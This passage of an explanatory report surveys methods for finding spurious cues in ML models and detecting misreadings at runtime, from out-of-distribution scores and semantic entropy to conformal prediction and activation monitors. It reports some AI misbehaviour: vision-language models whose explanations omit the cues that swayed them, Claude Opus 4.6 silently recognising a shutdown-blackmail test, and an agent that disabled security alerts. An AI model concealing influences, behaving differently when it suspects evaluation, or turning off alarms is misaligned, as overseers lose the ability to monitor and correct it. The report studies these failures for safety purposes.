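Rane and colleagues then audited a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A probe pointed to several concepts, including sex and body mass, but ICON attributed the final layer mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on a smaller sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. Most of the original network's accuracy above chance had probably come from recognising sex, although the smaller sample may also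 have contributed to the drop.

Crediting shared variation to the stronger concept reduces false alarms, but it could hide a real shortcut that nearly always matches the correct answer. ICON also detects only concepts that a simple weighted sum can capture. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with other tests.

### Editing X-rays to test a cue

A more direct test is to add the suspected cue and see whether the output changes. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an image generator that adds a chosen condition to a real chest X-ray while leaving the rest of the patient's anatomy largely intact. They added one condition at a time to X-rays with no recorded findings and checked how a diagnostic model's predictions for the *other* conditions changed.

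In all four models tested, the presence of one condition affected predictions for others that should have been kept separate. In the least affected model, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentiles. The models seem to have learned that a patient with one illness often has others, which is true on average but doesn't show that a patient with a lung mass also has a hernia.

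The test proves that the edit caused the change, but the edit may change more than the tester requested. Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited X-rays and found 93% realistic. However, an enlarged heart also appeared in 35 to 50% of the edits for most other conditions, and in 92% of those for fluid in the lungs. A model that then predicts an enlarged heart may be reading the image correctly. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Cooke and colleagues also warned that edits could contain changes too subtle for people to see.

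Adding the edited X-rays to the training data reduced the unwanted reactions but also taught the model a new shortcut. Because each edit added only one condition, the model tended to underestimate a second condition when one was already present.

### Does a model's explanation reveal the cue?

Asking a model to explain its answer takes much less effort than any of these tests. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) checked whether such explanations mention the cue that misled the model. They asked vision-language models about the colours of polygons and, without changing those colours, suggested a wrong answer through marks on the image, a written hint or both.

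For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they compared 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without any suggestion:

| | Marks on the image | Marks and a written hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the suggested wrong answer | 44 (88%) | 49 (98%) |
| Chose it and mentioned no cue | 40 (80%) | 6 (12%) |

When both cues were present, the model's explanations became more open, but its answers got worse. A developer who counted only hidden influence would have recorded a large improvement. The explanations were also incomplete. For 35 of the 49 wrong answers, they mentioned the written hint but not the marks.

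Telling the model to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't make it more accurate. On 40 scenes, the number of wrong answers that didn't mention a cue fell from six to zero, but the model still chose the suggested answer 39 times.

The main results come from small open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. In exploratory runs with newer commercial models, GPT-6 Luna followed misleading cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. It did not follow the cues on any of 48 questions about recoloured photos. If a model mentions a cue in its explanation, that is a good reason to test whether the cue affects its answers, but cues it doesn't mention may affect them too.

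### Cues that nobody suspects

Most of these methods work only if someone already suspects the cue. A tester has to think of place names before swapping them, and ICON found sex in the brain scans only because someone had supplied it as a concept. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that choosing which edits to make generally takes expertise in the subject. The method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) doesn't require people to mark where a cue appears, but someone still has to choose a sensitive attribute to test. A second model is trained to detect that attribute, and the method checks whether the two models rank the same image regions as important.

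Contrast sets avoid this problem because their writers need to know only which fact should decide the answer. However, 1,000 examples typically take 17 to 50 hours of expert time, and a failure doesn't show which cue caused it. For partial-input tests, the tester only has to choose what to remove, but the tests usually require training another model and can miss cues that combine several parts of the input.

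Clustering errors or heat maps can reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, as with the blue padding. Delzer and Bender note that audits based on explanations have repeatedly found hidden failures in otherwise accurate models. But clustering requires many examples and someone who can interpret the clusters. ICON's unexplained share can also be a warning. This share was about 22% in a network that estimates age from brain scans. That could mean a concept was missing or was too complex for the method, but ICON does not distinguish between these possibilities.

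All of these searches can miss very rare cues. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) planted a small pattern in training images of one class, then measured how often adding it to test images raised the predicted probability of that class. One to three planted images, in datasets of at least 50,000, were enough for networks to learn the connection. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data might not contain the pattern.

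## Can a system detect its own misreading while it runs?

Tests before release can't cover every input, so developers also look for warning signs while a system is in use. At that point they have no correct answers to compare the output with, so a warning has to come from the input, the output or the values the model computes internally.

### Scoring how familiar an input is

Out-of-distribution detection covers methods that flag inputs unlike the training data. Most of them calculate a score from an ordinary classifier. The classifier gives each class k a raw score f_k(x) and turns the raw scores into probabilities:

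p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ exp(f_j(x))

The simplest method raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. Another uses the energy score, where a higher (less negative) value suggests an unfamiliar input:

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(f_k(x))

For a classifier with three classes, the two scores can look like this:

| Raw scores | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.98 | −5.0 |
| 2, 1.9, 1.8 | 0.37 | −3.0 |
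| 2, −2, −3 | 0.98 | −2.0 |

Both methods rate the second input as less familiar than the first. The third input's raw scores are all 3 points lower than the first's. The gaps between classes are unchanged, so the highest probability is the same and only the energy score differs.

A different approach measures how far an input lies from the training data in feature space, usually in the layer just before the output. Let e(x) be the input's features, μ_c the average features of class c, and S a matrix that records how much the features normally vary. The Mahalanobis distance is:

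D(x) = smallest value over all classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The matrix S⁻¹ makes unusual deviations count for more. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 3 units adds 1 to the distance when the feature's standard deviation is 3, but 9 when it is 1.

Developers usually set the alarm threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. They then measure how many unfamiliar inputs also pass.

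### A confident score from a misleading background

A strong spurious cue can make all of these scores miss an error. If a bird classifier relies on the background, a landbird on a lake might get a raw score of 5 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", which gives a highest probability of 0.99. Landbirds and lakes were both common in training, so none of the scores flags the image.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested a more extreme case on a small, now dated network. They trained it on the Waterbirds images, then showed it land and water scenes with no birds. On average, it classified 94% of the water scenes as waterbirds. When 90% of the training birds had their usual background, the energy test classified 74% of the birdless scenes as familiar.

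The correlation explains only part of this failure. When the background predicted nothing about the bird in training, 60% of the birdless scenes still passed, and results varied by about 12 points between runs. With 70% of the training birds on their usual background, the share of images that passed was:

| Score | Birdless land and water scenes | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 74.7% | 47.5% |
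| Energy | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.4% | 0.8% |

The distance score caught nearly all the unrelated pictures but missed most of the birdless scenes.

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a detector for cases where the spurious cue is unknown. It is meant to flag images that contain the cue but none of the classes the model learned. A landbird on a lake belongs to one of those classes, so even a perfect detector of this kind would not flag it.

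### Unfamiliar is not the same as misread

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores can't solve the problem. A classifier trained only to separate its own classes doesn't need to learn what separates them from everything else. The researchers trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network produced nearly the same features for dogs as for cats. The distance score rated a dog as less familiar than a known image only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

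A classifier's highest class probability is low when the model spreads probability across several classes, which also happens with familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photos show several objects and could reasonably have more than one label. Scores based on the model's output barely separated these photos from unfamiliar ones. Across 14 image classifiers, such scores also missed an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

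The usual remedies had serious limits. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on images from outside its familiar classes improved detection on most tests, but lowered accuracy on shifted versions of the familiar classes by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the unfamiliar images used in training resembled those the network later encountered. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", also put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice. Methods that estimate uncertainty about the model's parameters got worse with more training data, because that uncertainty shrinks. Larger models and broader pretraining helped, though slowly.

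The criticism is weaker if the aim is to catch errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. A classifier that has to name one object in a crowded photo may well name the wrong one, so a low probability for its top answer is a useful warning. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) treats the two aims as separate problems and notes that methods tuned to spot unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at spotting errors.

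Flagging every unfamiliar input could also be a nuisance. In one test by Li and colleagues, a language model trained on one collection of sentence pairs treated more than 95% of the pairs from another collection, SNLI, as familiar. They count this as a failure, but both collections pose the same task, so the model may have interpreted many of those pairs correctly. They acknowledge that developers often need a model to handle mild shifts in its inputs more than they need it to report them.

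A model can also misread a familiar input and still classify it correctly, for example when it recognises a cow by the green pasture around it. None of these scores is designed to detect that.

### Why likely images can be foreign

An older idea was to train a generative model to estimate the probability density p(x) of an image, then flag images with a low density. In the late 2010s, researchers found that such models sometimes assigned higher densities to unfamiliar kinds of images than to images like their training data.

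An image can have high density and still be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but almost every real sequence contains tails. In the same way, an image unlike the training data can have a higher density than any training image.

Even a perfect estimate of p(x) leaves out half of the comparison, because what matters is how much more likely the input is under the foreign distribution. Li and colleagues use an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign ones follow a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then:

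p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar) = exp(2x − 2)

At x = 1 the ratio is 1, so the input could equally well come from either source. At x = −3 it is about 1 in 3,000, so the input is almost certainly familiar. Yet the density of familiar inputs is 55 times higher at 1 than at −3, so a detector based on p(x) would wrongly flag −3 instead of 1. Newer generative models have the same problem, and a diffusion model in the same study also failed badly at detecting foreign images.

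### Sampling several answers

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so the probability of its exact words says little about whether it is sure of their meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure uncertainty about meaning. Their method samples several answers to one question and groups those that imply each other. If a share p_c of the answers falls into group c, the semantic entropy is:

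H = −Σ p_c × ln p_c

Suppose a model has to say how late a sign allows parking. If six of ten answers mean 4 p.m., three mean 6 p.m. and one means any time, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten mean 4 p.m., the entropy is 0, even if each is worded differently. Counting those ten wordings as separate answers would give 2.30.

For longer texts, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies the method to one claim at a time by checking whether each of 25 other samples supports the claim, contradicts it or is neutral.

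Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that tend to change from one sample to the next. But a misreading often has a consistent cause, such as a learned expectation or a shortcut, that pushes every sample towards the same wrong answer. In Jo's car-wash test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving in 20 trials with the plain question, so the entropy of its answers would have been close to zero.

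*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied such repeated errors. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones or more. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models. All four types of detector in the study performed poorly on consistent errors. Adding evidence from the internal numbers of a second language model improved detection considerably, because different models often make different consistent errors.

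*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than the probabilities of individual words, and recommends it as a safety gate in hospitals. It could be a useful filter there, but low entropy would not show that the model had read a patient's record correctly.

Sampling also requires many more model calls. An agent that takes 50 steps and samples ten answers at each needs 500 calls instead of 50. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal numbers without extra samples. But as Matsnev points out, companies that sell access to their models usually keep these numbers hidden, so outside developers often have to ask the model how confident it is.

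### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its answers with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Its calibration error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

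Good calibration alone doesn't help find errors. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

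Recent results are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random with suitably low confidence. Larger size and more reasoning generally improved scores, but newer models were not always better. Two models beat the human baseline, which came from a single tester.

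Calibration matters most for high-confidence answers, because people are least likely to check them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs and found that most models' confidence was least reliable at its highest level. GPT-5.2 was the main exception, with a gap of less than 1 percentage point between confidence and accuracy at that level. The gap was 5 points for Claude 4.5 Opus and 12 for Gemini 3.1.

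In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, although it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it settled. Choosing problems by the model's own estimates favours those whose chances it overestimates, so it may be less overconfident about problems that someone else picks.

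A model can also lose its calibration when the inputs change. When the bird classifier that relies on backgrounds reports 95% confidence, it is right about 95% of the time on photos like those in training, but far less often once half of the backgrounds are swapped.

### Declining to answer

A system can abstain, or decline to answer, when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it still answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the error rate among the remaining answers if errors are concentrated at low confidence. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs:

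| Inputs answered | Coverage | Errors among answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| Confidence of at least 80% | 85% | 37 | 4.4% |
| Confidence of at least 95% | 60% | 12 | 2% |

For abstention to work, a model's confidence scores only have to rank its answers roughly by how likely they are to be correct. An overconfident model can still abstain well if its developer sets the confidence threshold using measured error rates instead of taking the model's percentages literally.

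The last 12 errors are the hardest to remove. They will often include misreadings caused by a strong cue, because the same cue produces both the wrong answer and the high confidence. Raising the threshold further would mostly discard correct answers. How much coverage to give up depends on how much harm an error would do, as it does when an agent decides whether to ask its user a question.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

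Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. The developer first takes n labelled examples that the model did not train on. For each, they calculate how badly the model did:

s_i = 1 − p(correct answer for example i)

They then choose an acceptable failure rate α and sort these values from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to the next whole number. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q.

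With 99 examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest value. Suppose it is 0.75, so an answer needs a probability of at least 0.25 to enter the set. The raw scores (5, 1, 0) then give a set with one answer. The raw scores (2, 1.9, 1.8) correspond to probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so the set contains all three answers. A system could act when the set has one answer and abstain when the set is larger.

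If the new example comes from the same distribution as the 99 others, its value of s is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct answer when that value is among the lowest 90, so the chance of this is at least 90%. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a bad model will produce large sets.

The 90% is an average over all inputs. In a hospital where 5% of X-rays come from a portable scanner, the sets could contain the right answer for 92.6% of the other X-rays and only 40% of the portable ones, and the guarantee would still hold.

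A distribution shift can break it. Suppose the bird classifier always gives a probability of 0.95 to the bird that fits the background and 0.05 to the other. On photos like those in training, 95% of the values are 0.05 and the rest are 0.95, so q is normally 0.05 and every set contains only the bird that fits the background. These sets are right 95% of the time on such photos but 50% of the time when half of the photos have swapped backgrounds, and nothing in the output warns the user of the change.

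Under a pure covariate shift, developers can restore the guarantee with importance weighting, but the limits of that method apply here too.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A monitor can also look for signs of a misreading in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team is turning to such monitors. The usual alternative is to read a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

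*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating activations into text. The method trains one copy of the model under study to describe a set of activations in words and another copy to reconstruct the activations from that description. A description scores well if the reconstruction is close to the original.

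Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It refused and never wrote that it might be in a test, but the translated activations described a "constructed scenario", according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. In ten of 16 evaluations, the translations indicated suspicion of a test more than 5% of the time. In most of the 16, the model almost never expressed that suspicion in writing.

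Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so a description can be wrong or misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

Even a perfect translation would reveal only how the model interprets its input, so the monitor also needs independent information about the truth to recognise a misreading. An operator knows whether an agent is connected to live systems, so a translation showing that the agent interprets its environment as a simulation could trigger an alarm. The translation "waterbird" would be much less useful, because the operator doesn't know which bird is in the picture.

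Simpler monitors track individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Misreading is harder to define than harmful text, and a developer would have to collect labelled examples of many different mistakes to build a monitor for it.

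### What to do after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the system has something safer to do. It could decline to answer, gather more evidence, consult a different model or choose a reversible action. It could also act more cautiously, as Waymo's cars now do when they slow for a possible construction zone. Stopping is not always safe, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Developers therefore have to choose a fallback for each kind of situation in advance.

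The system also must not be able to turn off the alarm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent misread this as covering monitoring notifications too, and disabled security alerts.

Many systems hand the decision to a person, which helps only where the person is more accurate than the model. Suppose a reviewer gets 90% of the cases in the abstention example right. If the system hands over the 150 inputs with less than 80% confidence, the reviewer makes 15 errors and the model makes 37 on the rest, for a total of 52 instead of 100. If it also hands over the 250 inputs with confidence between 80% and 95%, the reviewer makes 40 errors and the model makes 12. The total is still 52, because the model already gets 90% of those 250 inputs right, but the reviewer has to handle 400 inputs instead of 150.

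False alarms make the reviewer's task harder. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 inputs, 100 of them unfamiliar, and passes 95% of the familiar inputs and 60% of the unfamiliar ones. It raises 495 false alarms and 40 correct ones, so a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 93% of the time. The reviewer never sees the 60 unfamiliar inputs that the detector passes.

A person may also have too little time to react. In Tempe, Uber's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. An alarm at that point would hardly have given someone time to look up, understand the scene and brake. Even with enough time, people can give a wrong answer, as Waymo's remote assistant did in Austin, or overlook a correction, as the principal did at Kenwood High School.
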